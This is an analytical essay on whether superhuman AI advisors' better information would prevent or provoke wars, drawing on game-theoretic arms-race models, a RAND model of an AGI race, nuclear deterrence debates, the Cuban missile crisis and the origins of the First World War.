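Two simple games show when knowing a rival's aims can stop an arms race. In both, each state chooses to arm or restrain itself without seeing the other's choice. State A's payoff is listed first.

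| First game | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A arms** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each state likes mutual restraint best, as both liked compromise best in Stein's second crisis game. Jervis compares this to a stag hunt, in which hunters eat well if they all stay at their posts, but the others go hungry if one leaves to chase a rabbit. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A and arming is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so restraint is at least as good when *p* is one half or more.

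As in Stein's game, advisors can secure peace by correctly reporting the rival's preferences, provided both governments know that both have this information. The governments still have to tell each other what they intend, because if each expects the other to arm, both will arm even with this information.

| Second game | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
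| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the payoff for arming alone rises from 2 to 4, perhaps because the stronger state could take territory, and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. When B restrains itself with probability *p*, arming is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A, which is always 1 more than restraint. A therefore arms even if it is certain that B will restrain itself, so knowing more about the rival cannot stop the race.

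Advisors can still help if the states play the second game year after year, because each can threaten to arm in response to cheating. Suppose a payoff next year is worth 80% as much as the same payoff now, and a state that catches its rival cheating arms from then on. A state that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and 1 a year afterwards, instead of the steady 3 it would get by complying. Cheating leaves it worse off if discovery takes four years or less, but better off if discovery takes five. An advisor that cut the time needed to detect a secret weapons programme from five years to four could therefore save an agreement without changing either state's preferences.

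### How a small doubt spreads

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) shows that even in the first game, a little uncertainty about the rival can be enough to start a race.

Suppose each government also gets a private benefit from arming, such as votes from towns with weapons factories. This benefit can be negative if voters resent the expense. It is equally likely to be anything from −0.9 to 1.1, and only the government itself knows it. The 5% of governments with a benefit above 1 will arm whatever the rival does, while the other 95% would all prefer mutual restraint.

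But every government must now allow for a 5% chance that its rival will arm. This makes restraint too risky for another 5% of governments, those with a benefit between 0.9 and 1. The chance of facing an armed rival is then 10%, so those with a benefit between 0.8 and 0.9 arm as well. The share rises by 5 percentage points at each step of the reasoning until every government arms.

If advisors on both sides could see the other government's private benefit, restraint would be possible in 90% of such pairs (0.95 × 0.95). But each government must also know that the other has this information. If A learns that B is peaceful but thinks B is still guessing about A, A expects B to arm and so arms too. Two equally good advisors could therefore fail to prevent the race because neither government knew how good the other's advisor was.

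Talking may help rival states avoid an arms race. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) reports Baliga and Sjöström's finding that messages that are free to send can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero if states that always arm are rare enough.

### Reassurance and its limits

When talk isn't enough to reassure a rival, a peaceful state can take a risk that an aggressive one would avoid. Andrew Kydd developed this idea in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Suppose each of two states thinks there is a 40% chance that the other has the preferences of the first game and a 60% chance that it has those of the second. Since 40% is less than half, both arm.

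Now suppose the two states divide their weapons into two batches and decide about one batch at a time, with the payoffs split in proportion to the size of each batch. If the first batch is 60% of the total, a peaceful state does best to give it up, while an aggressive one does best to keep it. An aggressive state could give up the first batch to appear peaceful and then cheat on the remaining 40%, but it would miss the chance to gain more by cheating on the first 60%. Each side therefore learns whether the other is peaceful or aggressive before deciding about the second batch.

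In this example, the first batch has to be between about 55% and 80% of the total. A first batch of 20% would not work, because an aggressive state would willingly give it up to cheat on the other 80%, so small goodwill gestures may prove very little. If each side puts the chance that the other is peaceful below one in six, no first step works. An advisor could calculate how big the first step should be, but leaders would still have to accept the risk.

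Gyarmathy and Lukyanov model reassurance in longer cycles of mistrust, in which members of two groups meet repeatedly. Each member has only an unreliable memory of what the other side did at the last meeting, and some groups are permanently hostile. A peaceful member who believes the other side attacked last time can give something up to send a private message of reassurance. If the sacrifice is too small, hostile groups copy the message, and if it is too large, nobody sends it. When the sacrifice is between these extremes, the message prevents some conflicts from starting.

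In the private version of the model, reducing misperception prevents many conflicts but lengthens those that start. A conflict between two peaceful groups ends only when someone mistakes an attack for restraint. If people make such mistakes 10% of the time, a conflict lasts ten meetings on average. An advisor that reduced the error rate to 1% would prevent many false alarms, but the remaining conflicts would last a hundred meetings on average. Real governments keep archives and can propose a truce, so this result does not apply to them literally, but it shows how an accurate memory of past hostility can prolong a conflict.

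If news of a successful reassurance leaks, later generations may trust each other permanently, while news of a failed one can leave them in permanent distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer private channels unless the public can be relied on to build on a success. Superhuman advisors that are good at uncovering secrets would make those channels harder to keep private.

### The bomber and missile gaps

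American fears of Soviet bombers and missiles are a good test of how better information affects an arms race. In 1955 the Soviet Union displayed its new long-range bombers in flights over Moscow, and American observers concluded that it was building them quickly. Intelligence agencies soon forecast several hundred by about 1960, but the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 by then. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the country in July 1956, and the agencies cut their forecasts when photographs of airfields showed far fewer bombers than expected.

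In early 1960, amid fears of a missile gap, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. The U-2 had covered only part of the country, and its flights over Soviet territory ended in May 1960 when the Soviets shot one down. That August a Corona satellite returned its first photographs. By September 1961 the estimate had fallen to 10 to 25 launchers, and the true number seems to have been about four.

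The United States nevertheless went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles and others on submarines. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, gave the main reason in a 1967 speech. The Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, and the United States had insured itself against that. He said that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed such a large arsenal. The photographs showed what the Soviet Union had, but American planners had to prepare for what it might have five years later.

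The United States also had domestic reasons to build missiles. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and the Air Force wanted far more missiles than it got. An advisor that forecast Soviet production correctly would have removed McNamara's reason for building but not the domestic ones.

The correction also hurt the Soviet Union, which could no longer hide its weakness behind exaggerated American estimates. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was well ahead. According to research that Jervis cites, Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to gain greater security against an American first strike.

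Jervis thinks the competition after the mid-1960s resembled a security dilemma. Leaders on both sides feared falling behind more than they hoped to get ahead, and he believes that more empathy and ingenuity could have moved them towards a common interest. In Europe the Soviet army was larger than it needed to be and organised to attack, which alarmed the West and made the Soviet Union less safe. This posture persisted partly because few civilian leaders in Moscow knew much about it. A Soviet advisor could have helped a great deal just by explaining to the Politburo how its army looked to the West.

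### Inspections that help an attacker

If each side is willing to restrain itself as long as the other does, inspections can give both the confidence to do so. But Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promises, but not so much that its rival learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the Cold War superpowers.

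Suppose A's inspectors must visit 60% of B's missile bases to be reasonably sure that B isn't cheating, but after they have seen half of the bases, A would know enough to destroy B's missiles in a surprise attack. Then no number of visits can satisfy both sides.

Superhuman advisors would change both the share of bases A must visit to detect cheating and the share that would reveal where B's remaining missiles are. A's advisor might detect cheating after visits to only 30% of the bases. But it might also locate the remaining missiles after visits to 20%, and then an agreement would still be impossible. Better analysis makes arms control easier only if it improves the detection of cheating more than it improves targeting. The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest could avoid this problem if B trusted them to report only violations.

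### Seeing a rival's programmes years ahead

Forecasts of a rival's future weapons can delay arming as well as hasten it. Suppose state A needs six years to develop a defence against a new bomber, but its spies would notice a rival building such a bomber only three years before it entered service. A can't safely wait for evidence, so it builds the defence just in case. An advisor that could reliably foresee the bomber eight years ahead would let A wait. Jervis similarly argues that when a rival's preparations are visible, peaceful states have time to respond and so can keep fewer weapons in the meantime.

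But if A's advisor predicts that B will start building the bomber in five years, A may begin its own programme now. B's advisor will predict that too, and B may decide to start earlier, so each government would be responding to weapons that had been predicted but not yet built.

In the first arms game, a forecast can cause what it predicts. Whether the forecast is that both governments will arm or that both will show restraint, it comes true if both believe it. Even an advisor with a perfect record may therefore have helped cause an arms race by predicting it. Before asking what B will do, A's leaders should ask how the answer would change if they publicly committed to restraint.

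### RAND's model of the race to AGI

Some of these problems may already affect competition over AI. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They compare American talk of a race to past cases in which groups with special access to information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed some powerful AI chips to go to China. But talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

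An advisor that corrected such a mistake would stop the race only if both countries preferred not to race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) identify when countries would have that preference in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a steady pace or sacrifice safety to go faster. If either goes faster, both suffer a harm *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

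Suppose the first country to reach AGI gets 100 and the other gets 40. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one hurries, the other has a 20% chance. The average payoffs are as follows.

| | B is steady | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is steady** | 70, 70 | 52 − *c*, 88 − *c* |
| **A hurries** | 88 − *c*, 52 − *c* | 70 − *c*, 70 − *c* |

Hurrying while the other is steady brings an extra 18 before the cost. If *c* is 10, this is the second arms game. Each country hurries whatever the other does, and both end up with 60 instead of 70. If *c* is 30, it is the first game. Each prefers to be steady if the other is, but will hurry if it thinks the chance of that is below 60%. In general, if the first country gets *F*, the second gets *S*, and a steady country beats a hurrying one with probability *x*, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

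(0.5 − *x*) × (*F* − *S*) > *c*.

The model assumes that both countries have the same information and judge the risks the same way, which is close to what ideal symmetric advisors would provide. They still race when the prize is large enough compared with the danger. Advisors could end a race by correcting leaders' estimate of the danger from, say, 10 to 30, but they would start one by correcting it from 30 to 10.

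In a version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn returns from ordinary progress until it does. Suppose *c* is 10 and each country chooses one pace and keeps to it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both can stay steady as long as the steady pace earns a country about 0.9 more per round than being the only one to hurry. If the chance is 50%, the steady pace must earn 8 more. A reliable forecast that AGI was close would therefore make restraint harder.

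Knowing exactly when the rivalry will end could be worse still. Abraham and colleagues note that players never cooperate in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they can't use future cooperation as a reward in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If both advisors knew the end date, they could remove the uncertainty that had made restraint worthwhile.

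Abraham and colleagues also stress that promises to go slowly need verification, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could itself help to monitor arms control. The advisors should also try to measure how much danger a second hurrying country adds. The model assumes the same harm whether one country hurries or both do, but Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it might be greater if both do. Suppose each hurrying country adds 30 to the harm. If B hurries, A then gets 22 by staying steady and only 10 by hurrying too. Staying steady is then best for each country whatever the other does, so two governments that understood this would not need to trust each other.

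## Doubts that deter, and what removing them would do

A government that would attack its neighbour if it were sure of success may hold off for decades because it isn't sure. If better foresight removed that doubt, the government might attack. Leaders may also hold back because they are unsure whether other countries would stay out, what would drive a nuclear power to use its weapons, or whether they could control a crisis. A superhuman advisor could remove some of these doubts much more easily than others.

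### Doubt about who would win

Suppose A would gain 30 from a successful attack on B and lose 70 from a failed one. A will attack only if its chance of success is above 70%. Over the years it has 100 opportunities, but it can't tell the good ones from the bad, so it puts its chance at 50% each time and never attacks.

A then gets an advisor that can tell them apart. In 50 cases it correctly reports an 80% chance of success, and in the other 50 a 20% chance. The average chance is still 50%, but A now attacks in half of the cases and wins 40 of those 50 wars. A gains 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 per attack on average, so it benefits from having the advisor.

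A weaker advisor that could only sort the cases into 60% and 40% would change nothing. A perfect one would still lead to 50 attacks, all successful. In the example of the tough and weak versions of B, the risk of war disappeared as the advisor became perfect, but here it does not.

As in the earlier examples, better information can prevent a war only if A would otherwise have attacked. When deterrence is working, A's estimate is already below 70%, so better information can cause attacks but can't prevent any. This is one way to understand Pruet and colleagues' remark that better understanding can encourage adventurism.

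In his 2025 essay for Perry World House, Fearon doubts that such forecasts would deserve much trust, because leaders cannot test a forecast of a war that will happen only once. They would struggle to tell whether an AI system's estimate was better than their own or badly misleading. If there is more than a one-in-three chance that the advisor's 80% is worthless and the true figure is still 50%, A should not go to war.

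Hacking adds another doubt. If each side may have broken into the other's military systems, no commander can be sure that a complicated operation will work. Fearon thinks this could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides were about equally exposed. An AI system that let one side find and remove every intrusion while disabling the other's communications would instead make war more likely.

### When the defender has an equally good advisor

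If B's advisor is as good as A's, B also knows which 50 cases are dangerous. It can move troops there from the 50 safe ones, and if that lowers A's chance from 80% to 65%, A won't attack. B can also offer a concession worth more than the 10 that A expects from attacking. Or it can restore A's doubt by choosing at random where to keep its reserves, since, as Fearon notes, even a very advanced AI system could not predict a coin toss made in private.

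None of this helps if B has too little time. A storm might ground B's aircraft for three days when reinforcements need a week to arrive. B may also be unaware of the danger if A's 80% depends on a secret weapon. Or B may have two weak places and enough reserves for only one. Conceding is dangerous if it gives A a mountain pass that makes the next attack easier, and A might mistake the troop movements needed to reinforce for preparations to attack.

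When B can respond in time, symmetric advisors prevent most of the extra wars, but B avoids war by giving up land or paying to keep more troops ready.

### Doubt about whether another country would fight

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan after recognising the government in Beijing in 1979. An American law of that year provides for arms sales to Taiwan and treats an attack as a matter of grave concern, but it does not commit American forces to fight. American governments have usually declined to say whether their forces would fight. President Biden said several times that American forces would defend the island, and his officials then said that policy had not changed.

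This policy, known as strategic ambiguity, is meant to restrain both sides. Beijing cannot count on the Americans staying out, and Taipei cannot count on their help if it provokes a war by formally declaring independence.

Suppose Beijing would attack if it put the chance of American intervention below 40%, and Taipei would declare independence if it put the chance above 80%. As long as both think it is 60%, neither acts. But suppose the chance is really 30% under some presidents and 90% under others. If advisors can tell which kind of president is in office, Beijing attacks when the chance is 30%, and Taipei declares independence when it is 90%.

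Beijing's advisor might not be able to tell whether the United States would fight for Taiwan, because a president may not have decided. Washington can also change the odds that it would fight by sending ships or making a public promise if its own advisor warns that Beijing now expects it to stay out. But if the United States really does not intend to fight, Beijing has learned the truth, and Taiwan can only arm itself or make concessions, however good its own advisor is.

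### Doubt about the nuclear threshold

Nuclear powers rarely say exactly what would make them use nuclear weapons. Suppose A is thinking of seizing land from a nuclear-armed B. Each kilometre A advances is worth 1 to it, and a nuclear war would be a loss of 200. A thinks B's threshold for using nuclear weapons is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 50 kilometres. Every kilometre beyond the tenth therefore adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. That is an expected loss of 5 for a gain of 1, so A goes no further than 10 kilometres. If A's advisor discovers that the threshold is 40 kilometres, A can take almost four times as much land.

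The same knowledge would stop a reckless A from blundering into nuclear war. If A had assumed that B would tolerate losing 30 kilometres and advanced that far, it would have had an even chance of crossing the threshold. An advisor that could locate the threshold might therefore make limited wars more common but nuclear wars less common.

Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker. North Korea's leader, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him. If both sides' advisors knew how much risk each side would accept, the side with the lower limit would still have to make a concession, but it could do so before either ran any risk.

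### Doubt about keeping control

Threats usually have to be firm, because a state that says it may fight is admitting that it may not. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described an exception he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". In a crisis, a false alarm or a panicking officer could start a war that neither government wants, and the danger grows as tension rises. A state can therefore frighten its rival by making the situation more dangerous for both, even if nobody believes it would start a nuclear war on purpose.

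In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. This can work because going faster steadily increases the risk of a crash. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would never go that fast. The hitchhiker would know this and keep the gun.

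If an advisor could tell leaders exactly which move would start a war, each side in a crisis could safely go right up to that limit, so doing so would no longer frighten the other.

Schelling thought this fear might have restrained China and the Soviet Union over Quemoy, a small island near the Chinese coast that Taiwan's government held and China shelled in 1958. Even if they expected everyone to try to keep a war small, they may have felt that nobody fully understood how small wars grow. He also pointed out that surviving one crisis does not prove the next will be safe, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the game safe.

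Whether a war would become nuclear may be the hardest of these doubts for an advisor to remove. Fearon argues that even a very advanced AI system could not predict this for a particular war, because too many small and hidden events affect the outcome. But leaders might wrongly believe that it could, and take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

Advisors might also make crises safer by catching false alarms, and that would weaken Schelling's threat. Suppose each crisis carries a one-in-twenty risk of all-out war, a figure Schelling used as an illustration, and good advice cuts this to one in two hundred. Leaders might then provoke crises more often, but the total risk of war would rise only if crises became more than ten times as common.

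### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, though his military chiefs wanted air strikes and an invasion. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Kennedy heard about both incidents that day. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, and warned Kennedy that Moscow could easily have mistaken the stray plane for a nuclear bomber.

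Kennedy did not know that Soviet officers in Cuba had fired on the first U-2 without permission from Moscow. He also did not know that Soviet forces on the island had nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an invasion. American photographs had shown a launcher that could fire nuclear rockets, but the Americans had no evidence of warheads for it. A Soviet general revealed at a conference in Havana in 1992 that the short-range weapons had been there.

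Another danger became widely known in 2002. On 27 October 1962, American ships had dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped talk him out of using it. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

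The crisis supports Schelling's idea, since both leaders had seen events slip out of their control and had reason to fear it would happen again. But it does not show that better knowledge would have made them bolder. An advisor that knew about the short-range weapons would have given Kennedy a stronger reason not to invade. An advisor with only the evidence Kennedy had could still have warned him that the launcher might have warheads.

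An overconfident advisor that treated the lack of evidence for warheads as proof that there were none would have made an invasion look much safer than it was.

### Whether nuclear forces can stay hidden

A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate. A few surviving weapons could destroy several cities, so an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all the weapons first. Doubt that it could do so is a large part of what deters it.

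Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (International Security, 2017) that technology is reducing this doubt. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo, and by 2017 the chance was about 90%. If an attacker fired two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would survive on average at the 1985 rate and two at the 2017 rate.

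States can hide missiles on trucks and submarines instead, but Lieber and Press think better sensors are making this harder too. The American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. Since then the United States has gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and computers that process their data faster. Rose Gottemoeller likewise warns in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that states may lose the ability to guarantee retaliation.

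As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the old rate, and the last of twelve planned American missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol.

A state may not notice that its forces have become vulnerable. Press (2023) writes in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that the United States was at times trailing every Soviet submarine during the Cold War, and that Moscow often did not know which side was ahead at sea. An advisor that discovered the trailing would have helped Moscow protect its submarines. But until they were protected, Soviet leaders would have had more reason to launch missiles at the first sign of an attack.

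Lieber and Press themselves say that states can still protect their nuclear weapons, though weaker states will find it harder. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that their analysis of how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads does not apply to countries as large as Russia or China, and that their evidence about submarines comes mostly from the Cold War. He adds that great powers have considered disarming small nuclear states in past crises but have never tried it, partly because they feared the conventional war that might follow. A government may therefore decide not to attack even if it has good odds of destroying its rival's nuclear weapons.

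### Decoys, deception and other countermeasures

Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat an attempt to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, even if the attacker had very advanced AI. A state could build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or keep missile submarines in large lakes. If a rival developed perfect missile defences, the state could smuggle bombs into the rival's country. Some of these options sound implausible, but an attacker would have to rule out all of them.

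The attacker would also have no way to rehearse. Suppose it has to destroy 20 mobile launchers and has the same independent chance of destroying each. If that chance is 90%, it destroys all 20 only 12% of the time, but at 99% it does so 82% of the time. An advisor would therefore have to know the chance for each launcher very precisely without testing the attack.

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist makes the related argument that more data will not give attackers a complete picture. As Lin explains in a review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), some of the data will be wrong or planted, so an analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore. If that theory is wrong, more data may not help. Combining reports from many sensors can also require so much computation that even very powerful computers could not finish in time for an attack.

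Lin notes that the second argument applies to the worst cases, and that an approximate answer may be good enough in others. But he finds it absurd to assume that a state would watch its forces become vulnerable and do nothing. The state knows its own missiles better than an attacker does and can test ways of hiding them against a simulated attack.

Geist expects AI to be good at this kind of deception. He imagines "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes as combining faked images, false signals and radar deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents such deception as a reason nuclear deterrence might hold. Press is less convinced, because AI is also good at finding faint patterns in noise and should improve with more training data.

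If both sides have equally good advisors, the side hiding its weapons seems to have the advantage, since it succeeds if even a few survive. Horowitz adds that after finding a launcher, the attacker must send its position to a weapon and hit the launcher before it drives away, and must do this for all the launchers at once.

New submarines take many years to build, while a better way of analysing old sensor data might take only weeks to develop. Fearon thinks a first strike launched in cold blood is unlikely. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first, and about the arms race that states may start to restore their second-strike capability.

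A state could become dangerous if it believed, even falsely, that its nuclear forces were vulnerable to attack. Horowitz argues that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to take risks with AI in their nuclear systems, such as automating attack warnings. An advisor that correctly told a government that its submarines were still hidden would therefore make both sides safer.

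### When doubt leads to war

Ambiguity can also cause wars. Kreps blames it for the danger she sees in the years before AGI, and Pruet and colleagues note that a state that understands its rival poorly may strike first out of fear. In January 1950 Dean Acheson gave a speech listing the places in Asia that the United States would defend, and he left out South Korea. North Korea invaded that June, and the United States went to war to defend the South. Historians disagree about how much the speech mattered. Saddam Hussein's vagueness about his weapons did not prevent the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

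A doubt deters only leaders who recognise it. In the example with 100 opportunities, A knew that it could not tell the good ones from the bad. A more typical government might overconfidently see an 80% chance of success in some cases where it has no idea. If it made that mistake in 60 of the 100, it would attack 60 times without an advisor and 50 times with one. If it made the mistake in only 30, the advisor would raise the number of attacks from 30 to 50. But if B's equally good advisor helped it reinforce or concede in time in half of those 50 cases, only 25 attacks would remain, fewer than either government would have made without advice.

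The comparison is much less favourable for two nuclear powers that have avoided war with each other for decades. Such states almost never attack each other, so advisors would have few wars to prevent, and a single war that the advisors made possible could outweigh all the ones they prevented.

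## The First World War as the model of an unwanted war

People who think better information would make leaders less likely to go to war often have the First World War in mind. The Harvard scholars used it for their crystal ball argument, and *The New History of World War I and What It Means* (Lieber 2007) says it largely inspired both the idea of the security dilemma and the spiral model. If errors did not cause this war, the argument that better information prevents war loses its best-known example.

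### From Sarajevo to the British declaration of war

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. The head of Serbian military intelligence was behind the plot, though his government had not approved it. Some leaders in Vienna had wanted a war with Serbia for years and saw their chance. *July Crisis 1914*, by the historian Annika Mombauer in 1914-1918-online, follows the decisions that came next, most of which were based on a forecast.

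| Date | Decision | Forecast behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Germany promises Austria-Hungary full support, even if this means war with Russia (the "blank cheque") | Russia may stay out, and if it fights, Germany can beat it now but not in a few years |
| 7 July | Austro-Hungarian ministers plan an ultimatum that Serbia will almost certainly refuse | War with Russia is coming anyway, and later would be worse |
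| 23 July | Austria-Hungary delivers the ultimatum as the French president sails home from Russia | France and Russia are less likely to fight if their leaders can't confer in person |
| 25–26 July | Serbia accepts almost all the demands, Austria-Hungary breaks off relations, and Russia begins preparing for war | Russia can prepare without making war unavoidable |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | The war may stay local |
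| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilisation | A wider war is probably only days away |
| 1–3 August | Germany declares war on Russia and then on France | A fast attack can defeat France before Germany turns east |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany | Belgium may give way once it sees how serious its position is |

Many in Berlin also hoped that Britain would stay neutral. On 1 August the German ambassador in London misunderstood the British position and raised those hopes, and for a few hours leaders in Berlin tried to send the army only to the east. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, had refused to say what Britain would do because the cabinet was divided and he feared that a promise of support would make France and Russia more willing to risk war.

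### The case for error

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) is the best-known recent book to spread the blame widely. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016), Clark shows how separate decisions led to a result their makers often had not intended. He criticises the French president, Raymond Poincaré, for dismissing Austria-Hungary's case against Serbia, and Grey for putting his ties with France and Russia ahead of a peaceful settlement. He also thinks Russia's early military preparations worsened the crisis while Germany's army stayed fairly calm.

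Despite its title, Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* describes leaders who made deliberate choices. But their governments were so divided that none had a coherent policy for the others to work out. Even an excellent advisor would have struggled to predict what these governments would do, though it could have warned its own side against assuming that every move was part of a plan.

Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, blames a more specific error, the belief among generals and politicians across Europe that attackers would win quickly. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, expected a "brief storm". In fact, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage, as several recent wars had shown, including the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War.

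Some of the reasoning was bad. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, argued that machine guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, he said, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the attackers' advantage grows to 10,000 bullets a minute.

Foch forgot that men running across a field are easier to hit than men in a trench, an error any competent advisor would have caught. Suppose 2,000 attackers face 1,000 defenders, and each man fires ten shots a minute. If one in 1,000 of the attackers' bullets hits a defender and one in 100 of the defenders' bullets hits an attacker, then in a minute the attackers hit 20 men and the defenders hit 100.

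Jervis had already linked an advantage for the attacker to first strikes. Van Evera adds that belief in such an advantage makes expansion tempting and makes small changes in the balance of forces look decisive, so a state that expects to decline has more reason to fight soon.

A related belief was that countries give way to a strong power instead of joining forces against it. In February 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted that Germany's powerful fleet would make Britain hesitate to protect France.

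Lebow (2014), in *What can international relations theory learn*, argues more generally that leaders tended to underestimate how much choice they had and overestimate how much others had. They also overestimated how well they could predict events and control risks. An advisor could have corrected some of this by giving honest odds for each step, even without knowing what would happen.

### The case that Germany chose war

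In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had been planning an aggressive war since the Kaiser met his military chiefs in December 1912. He thought they hoped to escape growing trouble at home and isolation abroad, much of which they had brought on themselves. By the 1970s this was the standard view, but his critics never accepted his reading of the documents. For instance, the Kaiser's furious notes in the margins of reports could be evidence of a plan for war, or only of his bad temper.

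Lieber goes further than Fischer, arguing that German leaders went to war to dominate the continent and knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. Knowledge Should Be Free's *The New History of World War I and What it Means* (2021), a set of notes on his article, lists much of the evidence. Alfred von Schlieffen, who ran the German general staff until 1906, never found a way to defeat France decisively in his war games. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, decided not to invade the Netherlands partly because a neutral neighbour could keep supplies coming in during a long war. By 1911 or 1912, German planners were nearly certain that Britain would fight. Some of the officers who best understood how terrible the war would be were among the keenest to start it.

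This evidence is strong for the generals but weaker for the civilians. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* describes Schlieffen as convinced that Germany could beat France within weeks, while Moltke came to expect a long war. The general staff also hid many of its plans from civilian leaders. An advisor might therefore have improved Bethmann Hollweg's judgement just by telling him what Moltke already feared, though Bethmann Hollweg shared the army's view that war was inevitable and that 1914 was the best time for it.

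Herwig (2011), in *Military Doomsday Machine*, argues that small groups of men in every capital, not only Berlin, deliberately chose war and understood the dangers. In *New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), historians and political scientists disagree about how similar those choices were. Marc Trachtenberg finds that French and Russian leaders also thought about fighting before their position got worse, and that Germany was partly reacting to Russian moves. Dale Copeland replies that France and Russia mobilised only because they believed, correctly, that Germany was determined to fight. If Copeland is right, better advice in Paris and St Petersburg would have confirmed what leaders there already believed.

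Mombauer takes a position between Clark's and Fischer's. She writes that most leaders in Vienna and Berlin did not want a general European war but were willing to risk one. Vienna had ruled out a purely diplomatic victory. Her account fits the evidence best because it explains both the deliberate provocation of Serbia and the panic in Berlin when Britain seemed likely to join in.

Even if Fischer and Lieber are right about Germany's aims, the war was unwanted in the sense used here if German leaders would have avoided it had they known how it would end.

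### What each power wanted

In 1990 Levy examined whether the war happened because of leaders' interests and the limits on their choices or because they handled the crisis badly. He compared four outcomes: a negotiated peace, a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, a continental war that also involved Germany, Russia and France, and a world war that brought in Britain. On his reading, Germany most wanted a local war, then a continental war, then a negotiated peace, and least wanted a world war. Austria-Hungary also most wanted a local war, while Russia, France and Britain preferred a negotiated peace.

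Levy concluded that war was already likely when the archduke died, given the alliances and each state's interests and domestic problems. Leaders had only a little room to manoeuvre, and it shrank as the crisis went on. Advisors who arrived in July would therefore have had fewer options than advisors already in place for ten years.

Some invented numbers show how Germany's ranking turned forecasts into a decision. Suppose a local war is worth 100 to Germany, a continental war 60, a negotiated peace 40 and a world war nothing. If Germany backs Austria-Hungary, there is a 30% chance that Russia stays out. Otherwise there is a wider war, which Britain joins with probability *b*. Backing Austria-Hungary is then worth

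0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 × (1 − *b*) = 72 − 42*b*.

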